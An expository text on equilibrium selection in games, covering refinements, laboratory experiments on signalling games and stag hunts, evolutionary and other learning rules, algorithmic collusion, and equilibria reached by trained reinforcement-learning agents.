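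In two-player zero-sum games, an opponent's hostility makes no difference, because harming the other player is the same as helping oneself. Every safe or strategically robust equilibrium of these games is a Nash equilibrium. Random errors still matter, and quantal response equilibrium usually differs from Nash equilibrium. In two-player poker, a Nash equilibrium strategy therefore protects against a hostile opponent, but it does not predict how a careless one will play.

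Random errors seem the best assumption for people who try to do well and sometimes fail. Lanzetti and colleagues point out that quantal response equilibrium does not protect a player if the others depart from the predicted probabilities. Worst-case assumptions are more suitable when one bad outcome outweighs many good ones, as with the car. They can be too pessimistic about a hunting partner, who gains nothing from sabotage.

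In the inspection game, errors that happen have a different effect from errors that players only fear. In a safe equilibrium with *ε* up to 1/2, the hostile employer always inspects, but the rational employer inspects less often to compensate, so the overall rate stays at 1/2. The shirking rate also stays at 1/2, so behaviour matches the Nash equilibrium. In the logit quantal response equilibrium, both rates are 1/2 at every level of precision. Only strategically robust players shirk and inspect less, because each expects worse behaviour than actually occurs. If they played repeatedly, the worker in the example could notice that the employer inspects only 30 percent of the time, which makes shirking worth 7 and working worth 5. The higher payoffs last only while the worker fears more inspections than occur.

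## What people choose in experiments

Experimenters test these criteria by having people play games and paying them according to a payoff table. Most let each person play the same game many times, with a new or randomly chosen opponent in each round. People can then learn how others tend to play but have little chance to build a reputation with any one opponent.

### Refinements in signalling games

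In a signalling game, the sender knows something that the receiver does not, called the sender's type. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver sees it and chooses an action. If both types send the same message in equilibrium, the equilibrium depends on what the receiver would do after the other messages. Refinements limit what the receiver may believe about the sender's type after those messages.

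In *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*, Banks, Camerer and Porter (1990) had people play eight signaling games with two types, three messages and three actions. They ran 13 sessions with six people each, mostly students, and reshuffled the pairs every round. Each payoff point was worth 25 cents, and people earned about $20 on average.

Two of the games each had only one equilibrium outcome. People reached it in 56 and 68 percent of cases in the first five rounds, and in 76 and 81 percent in the next five. Each of the other six games had a more refined equilibrium and a less refined one.

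The simplest pair of equilibria tests empty threats. In the less refined equilibrium, both types of sender avoid the third message because the receiver plans to answer it with an action that gives everyone 0. But a receiver who got that message could get 1 or 2 by choosing a different action. In the sequential equilibrium, both types send the third message and each get 1 more than in the less refined equilibrium. In rounds 6 to 10, 73 percent of outcomes matched the sequential equilibrium and 22 percent matched the other one. No receiver who got the third message in those rounds carried out the threat.

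The remaining pairs use stricter conditions, each of which implies the ones before it:

- **Intuitive criterion:** the receiver does not attribute an unexpected message to a type that could not possibly gain from sending it.
- **Divinity:** if one type would gain from the message whenever the other would, and in further cases too, the receiver does not become less inclined to think that this type sent it.
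- **Universal divinity:** the receiver is certain that this type sent it.
- **Never a weak best response:** the receiver rules out a type if, whenever that type would be indifferent about sending the message, the other type would strictly gain from it.
- **Stability:** the equilibrium survives every small pattern of mistakes, as Kohlberg and Mertens required.

| More refined against less refined | More refined | Less refined | Neither |
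|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential against Nash only | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Intuitive against sequential | 68% | 3% | 29% |
| Divine against intuitive | 43% | 10% | 47% |
| Universally divine against divine | 37% | 32% | 31% |
| Never a weak best response against universally divine | 20% | 43% | 37% |
| Stable against never a weak best response | 56% | 6% | 38% |

An equilibrium's degree of refinement is a poor predictor of how often people will play it. Because the refinement conditions are nested, the more refined equilibrium in each of the six games is stable, but people reached it between 20 and 73 percent of the time. These results therefore don't show that people follow refinements up to divinity and no further.

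The senders' own payoffs explain more. In the game where the more refined equilibrium did worst, it gave type 1 senders 1 point and type 2 senders 4, while the less refined one gave both types 3. In rounds 6 to 10, 62 percent of type 1 senders chose the message of the less refined equilibrium, and 52 percent of type 2 senders chose the message of the more refined one. Receivers nearly always chose a best response to the senders' actual behavior.

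Experience may be able to override a refinement. In the game that tests the intuitive criterion, the less refined equilibrium holds only if receivers think an unexpected message came from type 1 with a probability of at least 2/3. Type 1 senders sent only 31 percent of these messages, so receivers learned from experience the belief that the criterion requires. If type 1 senders had sent enough of them in the early rounds, receivers would have learned the belief that supports the less refined equilibrium.

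In *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games*, Brandts and Holt (1993) varied the payoffs in two kinds of signalling game without changing which equilibria existed or which were more refined. The variations changed how people played early on, and under some of them people reached the less refined equilibrium more often. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games* finds that Brandts and Holt's account of how beliefs form correctly predicts which way people switch, but not how fast.

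*Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets* studied firms that knew more than investors about their own value and could burn money to prove it. Equilibrium dominance, the principle behind the refinement called the intuitive criterion, often predicted badly when the market had another sequential equilibrium that was better for everyone.

### Stag hunts without messages

One of the games in Charness's experiments is the stag hunt, with each payoff multiplied by ten and raised by 50 pesetas. When players could not send messages, 24 students in Barcelona chose Stag 40 percent of the time over ten rounds. Both players chose Stag in 21 percent of the pairings, both chose Hare in 40 percent, and they chose differently in the remaining 39 percent. Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance describes these choices well.

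Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck asked in 2001 whether it matters how much players lose by making a mistake. They had 192 people each play one of three stag hunts for 75 rounds. In each game, hunting stag was the better choice only if the other player was at least 80 percent likely to hunt stag too, so risk dominance favors the same equilibrium in all three. If we count the gain from both hunting stag instead of hare as 1, a player who deviated alone from (Stag, Stag) lost 0.09 in one game, 0.2 in another and 2 in the last. A player who deviated alone from (Hare, Hare) lost 0.36, 0.8 and 8.

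By round 8, 71 percent of people hunted stag in the game with the smallest losses from choosing the worse action, 55 percent in the middle game and 31 percent in the game with the largest losses. The 71 percent figure includes 64 people from a later experiment with equivalent payoffs. One explanation is that larger losses give people a stronger reason to switch to the better action, and Hare was better unless more than 80 percent of the others hunted stag.

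*Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* disputes this. The three games also differ in how much more Stag's payoff varies than Hare's. It varies nine times as much in the game with the largest losses and one and a half times as much in the game with the smallest. Increasing the losses from mistakes had no effect on choices when this ratio stayed constant, but changing the ratio alone had a sharp effect.

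Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, combined data from eight earlier experiments with 970 people. Stag was risk-dominant in two of the 18 treatments, and by round 8 nearly everyone in both hunted stag. In treatments where Hare was risk-dominant, the share of people hunting stag ranged from 0 to 90 percent, and a few whole sessions settled on Stag.

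They then ran a 15-round experiment in which people played 16 stag hunts at once against a single new opponent each round. Players always earned 90 points for hunting stag together and 60 for hunting hare together. The other two payoffs varied. The table shows how many of the 70 people in the main treatment hunted stag in the last round. Bold type marks where Stag is risk-dominant.

| Payoff from Hare if the other hunts stag | Stag alone pays 40 | Stag alone pays 30 | Stag alone pays 20 | Stag alone pays 10 |
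|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 50% | 21% | 11% | 9% |
| 65 | **84%** | 36% | 20% | 10% |
| 45 | **96%** | **80%** | **40%** | 19% |
| 25 | **97%** | **96%** | **91%** | **57%** |

People chose Stag more often when it required less confidence that the other player would choose it too, mainly once the required confidence fell below one half. Risk dominance was only a rough guide to their choices. When choosing Stag alone paid 20 and choosing Hare against a stag hunter paid 45, Stag was risk-dominant and 40 percent chose it. When those payoffs were 40 and 85, Stag was not risk-dominant, but 50 percent chose it.

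Risk aversion does not explain these choices. Another 70 people played for points that determined their chance of winning a fixed prize, so maximizing points was best whatever their attitude to risk. They made almost the same choices.

The size of the gain from coordination seems to matter as well. Three experiments used payoffs that, like the stag hunt, required a confidence of two-thirds:

- In a session of ten people that Straub ran in 1995, the losses from deviating were 0.2 and 0.4 times the gain from hunting stag together instead of hare. In round 8, 90 percent hunted stag.
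- In Charness's game, they were 0.5 and 1 times the gain, and 40 percent of choices were Stag.
- In the game of Dal Bó and colleagues with payoffs of 10 and 65, they were 0.83 and 1.67 times the gain. Over all rounds, 25 percent of choices were Stag.

The experiments also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Dal Bó and colleagues found that design affects people's choices. People hunted stag much more often when they played only one of the 16 games than when they played all 16 together. When they played all 16, they were also more likely to hunt stag, at least in the first round, if Stag was safer in the neighbouring games on the screen.

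### Group size and history

In 1990, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil studied a stag hunt for many players, in which each chooses an effort level and gets a payoff of *a* times the lowest effort in the group minus *b* times their own. Suppose that *a* is 2, *b* is 1 and efforts run from 1 to 7. Each player gets 7 if everyone chooses 7, but only 1 if everyone chooses 1. Any common effort level is a strict equilibrium, because a player who deviates alone in either direction loses 1 for each unit. All seven equilibria therefore survive refinements.

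Raising one's effort by a unit is worthwhile only if the chance that everyone else will match it is at least *b*/*a*, which is one half here. A player with one partner therefore needs to be 50 percent sure that the partner will match the increase, but a player with 14 partners who choose independently needs to be 95 percent sure of each.

Large groups quickly fell to the lowest effort, while small groups that stayed together reached the highest. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, notes that people systematically favoured some strict equilibria over others, and attributes this to uncertainty about what others would do. Di Girolamo (2015) found the same effect of size in much smaller groups, with groups of three coordinating more easily than groups of six.

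Charness describes two experiments in which events before a game helped people reach better equilibria. Both used a game in which each player's payoff depends on the group's median effort. In one experiment, from 1993, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil auctioned the right to play. Groups converged towards the best equilibrium after an auction but never without one. Forward induction predicts this, because players can infer that anyone who pays a high price expects a good outcome. But an auction also selects the most optimistic people, so players may not have drawn this inference.

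In 1996, Gérard Cachon and Colin Camerer changed the payoffs in later rounds so that people could make a profit only by coordinating on a high median. Play moved to higher equilibria when people knew that everyone faced this change, but not when they knew only about their own payoffs. People apparently expected others to avoid equilibria that lose money.

Experience with similar games can also help people coordinate on the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) had people play a series of different but related stag hunts, and when a convention emerged, it was to play that equilibrium. Dal Bó and colleagues saw a related pattern in the earlier experiments where hunting stag required 80 percent confidence that the opponent would too. People hunted stag more often if they could expect to meet the same opponent again.

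### Do promises help?

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, used a stag hunt in which hunting hare earned a player 800 whatever the other did, while hunting stag earned 1,000 if the other player also hunted stag and 0 if not. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, both players hunted stag in 0 percent of pairings without messages, 53 percent when one player could announce a choice, and 90 percent when both could.

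Aumann's argument does not apply to these payoffs, because a hare hunter gains nothing by misleading the other player. Clark and colleagues therefore compared these payoffs with a version in which a hare is worth 700 if both players hunt hare and 900 if the other player hunts stag. They recruited 160 people at the University of Manchester, who each played ten rounds, always against a new opponent.

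| Clark and colleagues' results | Hare always worth 800 | Hare worth 700 or 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag, no messages | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both hunt stag, both send messages | 70% | 18.5% |
| Announcements of Stag | 86% | 81% |
| Both keep an agreement to hunt stag | 137 of 148 times | 32 of 130 times |

The players announced Stag about as often in both versions, but their announcements were much less reliable when a hare hunter had a reason to lie, as Aumann predicted.

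Truthful messages were not enough to get people to settle on hunting stag either. In another version, a hare was worth 900 if both hunted hare but only 700 if the other hunted stag, so hare hunters had a reason to be honest. People kept 18 of their 25 agreements to hunt stag, but they announced Stag only about half the time and settled on (Hare, Hare). Apparently they did not think the extra 100 points for hunting stag together justified the risk of losing 900.

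In Charness's experiments, one player in each pair marked an intended choice on paper for the other to see before both chose. In the stag hunt, this raised the share of pairs that both hunted stag from 21 to 84 percent. With two riskier sets of payoffs, the share was 88 and 86 percent. Across all three games, 94 percent of senders who announced Stag kept their word, although a player planning to hunt hare always had a reason to announce Stag.

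Reluctance to break a written promise does not alone explain this result. In a control game, a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of message, 79 percent of senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of them cooperated.

The order of action and message mattered, as Farrell had suggested. When senders chose their action first and wrote the message afterwards, 82 percent still announced Stag, but only 57 percent of them had chosen it. Both players chose Stag in 38 percent of cases. Of the six groups of six people, two almost always chose Stag, two soon switched to Hare, and two kept playing a mix of the two.

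Charness also repeated the Manchester game in which hares are worth 700 or 900, using one-way written messages. Both players hunted stag in 84 percent of cases, compared with 18.5 percent in Manchester. The payoffs were the same, so the difference must come from the form of the messages or from the participants. One-way messages cannot conflict, and a written note may seem more sincere than a line on a screen.

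These results support Farrell and Rabin's view that a promise works if people expect it to work. Given how others behaved, the best plan in Manchester was to announce Stag and then hunt hare, while in Barcelona it was to announce Stag and keep the promise.

### Laboratory play and rational players

A good first predictor of play in a new stag hunt is how confident players must be that the others will choose Stag for it to be their better choice. The next is the gain from coordination relative to the losses from deviating. But it may be more useful to know whether the players can talk, how many of them must cooperate, and what they have played before. Letting players send messages quadrupled the rate of success in the stag hunt without changing any payoff.

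Evidence that students choose differently does not refute perfection or Harsanyi and Selten's theory as accounts of ideal rationality, but a rational player also needs to predict what others will do. In Banks and colleagues' games, about 30 percent of outcomes were not equilibria even in rounds 6 to 10, so errors were far from vanishing. Someone who knew this would do better to best-respond to the observed frequencies than to assume that everyone follows the refined equilibrium.

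The experiments bear more directly on Nash's second justification, in which populations learn from experience, because participants change their choices as they play. In Dal Bó and colleagues' game with payoffs of 10 and 65, 44 percent hunted stag in the first round and 10 percent in the last. The first-round choices, which come closest to pure reasoning about the game, were split almost evenly.

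## Which equilibria learning rules select

Nash's second justification becomes precise once we choose a learning rule, which states how players revise their strategies. We can then calculate which equilibrium a population reaches. Different rules lead to different equilibria of the same game, and some lead to none.

### Counting errors

Suppose 30 hunters repeatedly play the stag hunt in random pairs. After each round, they switch to the best response to the choices they have just seen. Stag is better if more than 20 hunt stag, and Hare is better if fewer than 20 do. The population's starting point therefore determines which of the two pure equilibria it moves to and stays at.

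In 1993 Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, added rare errors to models of this kind. In every round, each hunter also switches actions by accident with a small probability *ε*, so neither equilibrium lasts forever. Ten errors in the same round can upset all-stag, because the two actions are equally good when only 20 hunters hunt stag. Upsetting all-hare takes 20 errors. If *ε* is one in twenty, ten or more hunters err in the same round about once in 860,000 rounds, and 20 or more do so about once in six billion billion. The population therefore spends nearly all its time hunting hare.

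Mailath (1998) explains in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?* that, for any positive error rate, the process visits each state a fixed share of the time in the long run, wherever it started. A state is stochastically stable if this share does not shrink to zero as the error rate does. In symmetric two-by-two games with two strict equilibria, the stochastically stable state is the risk-dominant equilibrium, because upsetting it takes more errors. In Game 1, a single error upsets a population that always plays Down and Right, since Up and Left are then strictly better. Upsetting (Up, Left) requires everyone to err at once.

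Error counting also explains why large groups find it harder to cooperate. In one of Mailath's examples, a worker who chooses high effort gets 8 if every teammate does the same and 0 otherwise. A worker who chooses low effort always gets 3. In teams of two, high effort is better once more than 37.5 percent of the population chooses it, so it survives in the long run. In teams of three, both teammates must choose it, so the required share rises to 61 percent and low effort survives instead.

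With more than two equilibria, Young's method compares routes between them. For a given equilibrium, one arrow leaves each of the others, arranged so that following the arrows always leads to the given one. Each arrow is assigned the smallest number of errors that would move the population along it. The stochastically stable equilibrium is the one that has the set of arrows with the lowest total.

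### Which errors, and how long to wait

James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed in 1996 that the prediction depends on errors being equally likely in every state. Suppose the hunters err with probability *ε*³ while more than 20 of them hunt stag, and with probability *ε* otherwise. The probability of leaving all-stag is then on the order of *ε*³⁰, and that of leaving all-hare *ε*²⁰, so the population spends nearly all its time hunting stag. Suitable error rates can select any strict equilibrium of any game.

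Lawrence Blume replied that the risk-dominant equilibrium is still selected if the error rate depends only on how much payoff the error loses. Under the logit rule, for instance, the difficulty of upsetting an equilibrium is the sum of the payoff losses from the errors needed to leave it. If the hunters revise one at a time, the total loss is 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.1 = 5.5 in going from all-stag to 20 stag hunters, and 2 + 1.9 + … + 0.1 = 21 in going from all-hare to 20 stag hunters. Mailath concludes that Bergin and Lipman's result needs players who find some strategies easier to switch to than others, perhaps because those strategies are simpler. Real people quite possibly do, so the prediction is safest where the two actions are about equally familiar.

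The other objection is that the long run may never arrive. If *ε* is one in a hundred, all-stag lasts about four trillion rounds on average, and longer in larger populations. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, call the period in which jumps between equilibria occur the "ultralong run" and guess that it is too long to matter for experiments.

Glenn Ellison answered the waiting-time objection in 1993 with a model in which people play only against their neighbours. Suppose the 30 hunters stand in a circle and each hunts equally often with the person on either side. A hunter with one hare-hunting neighbour gets 2 from Stag and 2.5 from Hare, so switches to Hare. Two adjacent errors are therefore enough for Hare to spread around the whole circle, while a block of stag hunters among hare hunters shrinks from both ends. When *ε* is one in twenty, two neighbours err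 together in about one round in fourteen. The objection therefore applies mainly to populations in which everyone meets everyone.

### Hunters who like risk

The hunters so far compare average payoffs. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, let them value an uncertain payoff *R* at

(1/*β*) log E[exp(*βR*)],

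where E is the expected value. If *β* is positive, high payoffs count for more and the hunters seek risk. If it is negative, they avoid it, and as *β* approaches 0 the formula gives the ordinary average. With *β* = 0.5, an even chance of 4 or 0 is worth 2.87 instead of 2. In the stag hunt with 30 hunters, their method gives these results:

| *β* | Share of stag hunters at which Stag becomes better | Errors that upset all-stag | Errors that upset all-hare |
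|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.88 | 4 | 27 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 19 | 12 |

In large populations, the selected equilibrium changes from all-hare to all-stag at *β* ≈ 0.28. More generally, enough risk seeking selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and enough risk aversion selects the one whose action has the better worst case. An equilibrium that is better on both counts, as H is in the two companies' choice of a standard, is selected at every *β*.

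Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling *β*, so a population with *β* = 0.2, which hunts hare in the original game, would hunt stag if every payoff were twice as large. Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment is evidence against the theory as an account of human behaviour, because removing the effect of risk attitudes barely changed people's choices. The theory looks more useful for artificial learners, whose *β* a designer can set.

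### Learning without perfection

Perfection rules out weakly dominated strategies, but learning may not. In this game, Top weakly dominates Bottom, and Left is always better than Right:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Mailath analyses it with the replicator dynamic, in which a strategy's share of its population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. Suppose half the Row players start with Bottom and 90 percent of the Column players start with Left. Bottom's share falls only while some Column players still play Right. Right soon disappears, so Bottom's share falls to 47 percent and stays there.

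Game 1 differs because the advantage of Up over Down equals the share of people playing Left, which grows over time. The replicator dynamic therefore reaches (Up, Left), but slowly. If 1 percent of one population starts with Up and 1 percent of the other starts with Left, those shares take about 100 units of time to reach one half, compared with about 5 if Up were always better by 1.

#### The ultimatum game

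In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. In Gale and colleagues' version, the sum is 40 units and offers are whole numbers starting at 1. A responder's strategy is the smallest offer they will accept. By backward induction, the proposer offers 1 and the responder accepts.

They simulated the replicator dynamic with each strategy equally common at the start. Without errors, the proposers settled on an offer of 9. They then added learners who mistake the game for another and choose at random. The outcome depended on how common these learners were in each population, at rates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10:

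| Error rate of responders compared with proposers | Offer in the long run |
|---|---|
| At least ten times as high | 9 |
| The same | 7 |
| A tenth | 2 or 3 |
| A hundredth or less | 1 |

A proposer whose offer many responders refuse loses a lot and learns quickly. A responder who would refuse a low offer loses little, and nothing once proposers have stopped making such offers. The incentive to accept low offers therefore fades before all responders have learned to do so, and even a few random learners keep enough responders refusing that low offers remain unprofitable.

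Gale and colleagues argue that responders should err more than proposers, because they have less at stake when offers are low. When they let the error rate depend on the stakes, the offer was 9 at all 16 settings they tried. Myerson also assumed that mistakes are rarer when they lose more payoff, yet proper equilibrium supports backward induction. The results differ because Myerson's players choose a best response however small the gain, while these learners correct a mistake at a speed proportional to the payoff it loses them.

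The simulations do not match human behaviour closely. In experiments the most common offer is half, and some people keep refusing low offers, whereas refusals nearly vanish in the simulations. The figure of 9 also depends on the starting point. If all responders begin by accepting any offer of 3 or more, the offer settles at 3. Gale and colleagues ask readers not to remember the result for its number, but it does undermine the idea that experience alone would teach people to play the subgame perfect equilibrium.

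#### Beliefs that nothing corrects

The replicator model assumes that successful strategies spread, whether or not anyone understands why. Players who form beliefs see what others do, but not what others would have done in situations that never arose. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) discusses self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player plays a best response to beliefs that match everything the player observes. Beliefs about moves that play never reaches can still be wrong.

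In the entry game, an entrant who wrongly believes that the incumbent would fight stays out, and so never learns that the incumbent would accommodate. The outcome is the same as in the equilibrium with the empty threat, although the incumbent has made no threat.

With three players, learning may lead to an outcome that isn't a Nash equilibrium. In a game shaped like Selten's horse, players 1 and 2 each get 1 if both pass. If either drops, player 3 chooses *A* or *B* without knowing who dropped. Player 1 gets 3 from dropping if player 3 chooses *A* and 0 otherwise. Player 2 gets 3 from dropping if player 3 chooses *B* and 0 otherwise. Both pass if player 1 expects *B* and player 2 expects *A*. They can't both be right, but neither finds out because player 3 never moves. In a Nash equilibrium, they would have the same expectation about player 3, so they couldn't both pass. Player 1 would pass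 only if the probability of *A* was at most 1/3, and player 2 only if it was at least 2/3.

Players escape such traps by occasionally trying something else, which is the behaviour that player-compatible equilibrium builds on.

### Can players learn a mixed equilibrium?

In fictitious play, an old model of learning, each player chooses a best response to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. Fudenberg and Levine describe a game in which two players get 1 each if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. If both start out thinking the other is slightly more likely to choose B, they both choose A, then both choose B, and keep alternating forever. Each action's frequency approaches one half, as in the mixed equilibrium, but the players get 0 in every round instead of the equilibrium average of 1/2.

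If players instead respond with some randomness and change their strategies in small steps, they can settle on some mixed equilibria. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) proves that randomized best responses converge to a mixed equilibrium if the equilibrium and all the strategies near it meet a stability condition and the steps are small enough. At such an equilibrium, no nearby joint change gives every player a strategic gain, meaning a better result than the player would get by keeping the equilibrium strategy while the others change theirs. If the equilibrium itself fails the condition, some versions of the learning rule move away from it.

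If the players in the stag hunt choose stag with probabilities *p* and *q*, each has a strategic gain of 3(*p* − 2/3)(*q* − 2/3). This gain is positive when both probabilities are above 2/3 or both are below it, so learning moves the players away from the mixed equilibrium at *p* = *q* = 2/3. In matching pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss, and the mixed equilibrium is learnable.

So and Ma call this property strategic Pareto optimality, but it is weaker than the name suggests. In the stag hunt, both players have a strategic gain at (Hare, Hare), where they get 2 each instead of 8/3. Conversely, suppose each player in matching pennies also gets 5 whenever the other chooses heads. This bonus does not affect incentives, so the mixed equilibrium is still learnable. That equilibrium gives each player 2.5 on average, but they would get 6 and 4 if both chose heads. Mutual defection in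 the prisoner's dilemma is also a strict equilibrium, the easiest kind to learn.

Many learning rules never converge. Computer scientists often rely on no-regret rules, which guarantee a player a long-run average payoff at least as high as any single action would have earned against the same opponents' choices. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) construct no-regret rules that end up using only strictly dominated strategies. They also show that a stronger guarantee still allows chaotic play in very small games. But they find that learning moves away from some of the inefficient equilibria that theorists use to show how bad the results of selfish behaviour can be in routing and similar problems. A list of equilibria can therefore include outcomes that learners would never reach and omit behaviour that they would show.

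### Rules that maximize the total payoff

An engineer who controls many machines, such as the turbines in a wind farm, can choose the learning rule. In 2012 Bary Pradelski and Peyton Young designed one that leads to the pure Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff, in almost all games that have a pure equilibrium. In 2014 Jason Marden, Young and Lucy Pao designed one that leads to the actions with the highest total payoff, whether or not they form an equilibrium. Under both rules, players need to know only their own actions and payoffs.

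Shah and Marden (2026) describe the 2014 rule in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*. Payoffs *u* lie between 0 and 1, *ε* is small, and *c* is at least the number of players. Every player is either content or discontent.

1. A content player repeats their usual action and tries another with probability *εᶜ*.
2. If a content player's action or payoff changes, they accept the new situation with probability *ε*¹⁻ᵘ and otherwise become discontent.
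3. A discontent player chooses at random in every round and becomes content with the result with probability *ε*¹⁻ᵘ.

When everyone is content, leaving any outcome takes one experiment, which is equally rare at all of them. Outcomes differ in how easily players become content with them. All the players have to accept the same outcome, so their probabilities multiply and the exponents 1 − *u* add. The outcome with the highest total payoff has the smallest sum. If we divide the stag hunt's payoffs by 5, the sum is 0.4 at (Stag, Stag) and 1.2 at (Hare, Hare). With *ε* = 0.01, the players spend roughly 40 times as long at (Stag, Stag) as at (Hare, Hare).

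Shah and Marden show how one player who does not follow the rule can spoil this. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 0.5 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0.8 and the other player gets 0. If both follow the rule, they cooperate.

- If one player acts at random, the other never stays content for long.
- If one player always cooperates, the other learns to defect.
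- If one player's acceptance probability falls twice as steeply as the payoff declines, the process counts that player's payoff double. Defecting against a cooperator then scores 2 × 0.8 + 0 = 1.6, more than the 1.5 for mutual cooperation, so the deviant gets 0.8 and the other gets 0.
- A player can also use a rule that makes them discontent with anything but their highest possible payoff, and so secure that payoff in any game that meets the 2014 rule's conditions.

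No better design can avoid this problem as long as players see only their own actions and payoffs. Suppose a rule always maximizes the total payoff, but player 1 runs it on false numbers, treating 0.5 as 0.02 and 0.8 as 0.9. Player 2 cannot distinguish this from a game in which those are player 1's true payoffs. The false total is 0.52 for mutual cooperation and 0.9 when player 1 defects alone, so the process leads to player 1 defecting alone. Such rules therefore suit systems with a single owner better than players with conflicting interests.

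### Testing beliefs, and collusion

Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, study players who form beliefs and test them.

1. Each player holds a belief about how the others choose and plays close to a best response to it for a long block of rounds.
2. At the end of the block, some players check whether their belief fits what they observed. The observations may be noisy.
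3. A player whose belief fails the test draws a new one at random. A player whose belief passes usually keeps it, but still draws a new one with probability *ξ*ᶠ⁽ⱽ⁾. Here *ξ* is a small number, *V* is the total payoff the player expects, with later payoffs counting for less, and *f* is an increasing function.

Players who are doing well therefore explore less. As *ξ* goes to zero, the process spends nearly all its time at approximate equilibria, where everyone's beliefs are approximately right. Among these, it selects those that maximize the lowest *f*(*V*) of any player. The lowest value matters rather than the total because a single player's exploration can disrupt the equilibrium, and the player with the lowest *f*(*V*) explores most.

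In the stag hunt, this selects (Stag, Stag). In the battle of the sexes, both pure equilibria give the worse-off player 1, so the process favours neither if both players have the same *f*. If player 2's *f* is half as large as player 1's, the lowest value of *f* is 0.5 when both choose Opera and 1 when both choose Football, so the process selects player 2's favourite. A player who could choose their own *f* would have a reason to be hard to satisfy, much like Shah and Marden's deviants.

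In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus total output. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, each produces 4 and earns 16. If each produced 3, each would earn 18, which maximizes their combined profit. But if one kept producing 3, the other could earn 20.25 by producing 4.5.

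If the firms compete repeatedly and remember recent output, they can deter deviations from the collusive output by returning to 4 each for a while after one occurs. A deviation gains 2.25 and each round of punishment costs the deviating firm 2, so two rounds are enough if the firms are patient. Producing 4 in every round is also an equilibrium, and the existence of the collusive equilibrium does not show that firms will reach it.

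Wang and Wu show that their learning rule selects collusion. If the firms are patient, remember enough rounds and observe each other's output accurately enough, the rule's parameters can be set so that, in every stochastically stable outcome, the lowest profit among the firms is higher than the lowest in the single-round Nash equilibrium. If the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the best they could earn by producing equal amounts, which is the monopoly profit in the example. No one has to program the firms to maximize joint profit. Longer memory never lowers the worst-off firm's expected profit in the selected outcome, because a firm that remembers more can always ignore the oldest round.

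The proof applies to a procedure that requires the firms to know how profits depend on output, start and end their blocks of rounds together, and repeatedly restart the game to collect data. The number of possible histories also grows quickly. Two firms that each have 13 output levels and remember two rounds must plan for more than 28,000. The proof therefore shows that rules which explore less when profits are high can favour collusion, but it is not a prediction about the pricing software that firms use today.

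### What each rule assumes and selects

| Learning rule | What players observe | What survives in the long run | Stag hunt | Game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response with equally likely rare errors | Others' choices | The equilibrium that is hardest to upset | (Hare, Hare) | (Up, Left) |
| The same, with enough risk seeking | Others' choices | The payoff-dominant equilibrium, if both are strict | (Stag, Stag) | (Up, Left) |
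| Replicator dynamic | How well each strategy does | Depends on the starting point | Either | (Up, Left), slowly |
| Content and discontent players | Own actions and payoffs | The highest total payoff, even if it is not an equilibrium | (Stag, Stag) | (Down, Right) |
| Belief testing | Signals of others' actions | The approximate equilibrium with the highest lowest payoff | (Stag, Stag) | (Up, Left) |

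Belief testing selects (Up, Left) in Game 1 although (Down, Right) gives both players twice as much. A Row player who is certain that Column will play Right finds Up and Down equally good and chooses each half the time, so Column's belief that Row plays Down would fail its test. The content and discontent players can stay at (Down, Right) because they keep doing what they are used to until their payoff changes, rather than choosing best responses.

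## Trained AI agents that reach different equilibria

AI agents often learn to play games by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and shifts towards those that have earned the highest rewards. When several agents train together, each learns while the others are also learning. Training starts from random behaviour and continues with random exploration, so the equilibrium the agents reach depends partly on chance.

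### Pairing agents from separate runs

Suppose two agents train in the stag hunt, and each starts with a probability of hunting stag drawn at random between 0 and 1. If both start above 2/3 (1/9 of the possible starting points), Stag is the better action for each, and both learn to hunt stag. If both start below 2/3 (4/9 of the starting points), both learn to hunt hare. If they start on opposite sides of 2/3, the outcome depends on which agent changes faster. The same program can therefore reach different equilibria in different runs.

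For this reason, Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns that convergence to a Nash equilibrium does not measure performance. In a battle of the sexes with payoffs of 2 and 1, an agent's expected payoff at an equilibrium may be 2 or only 0.67.

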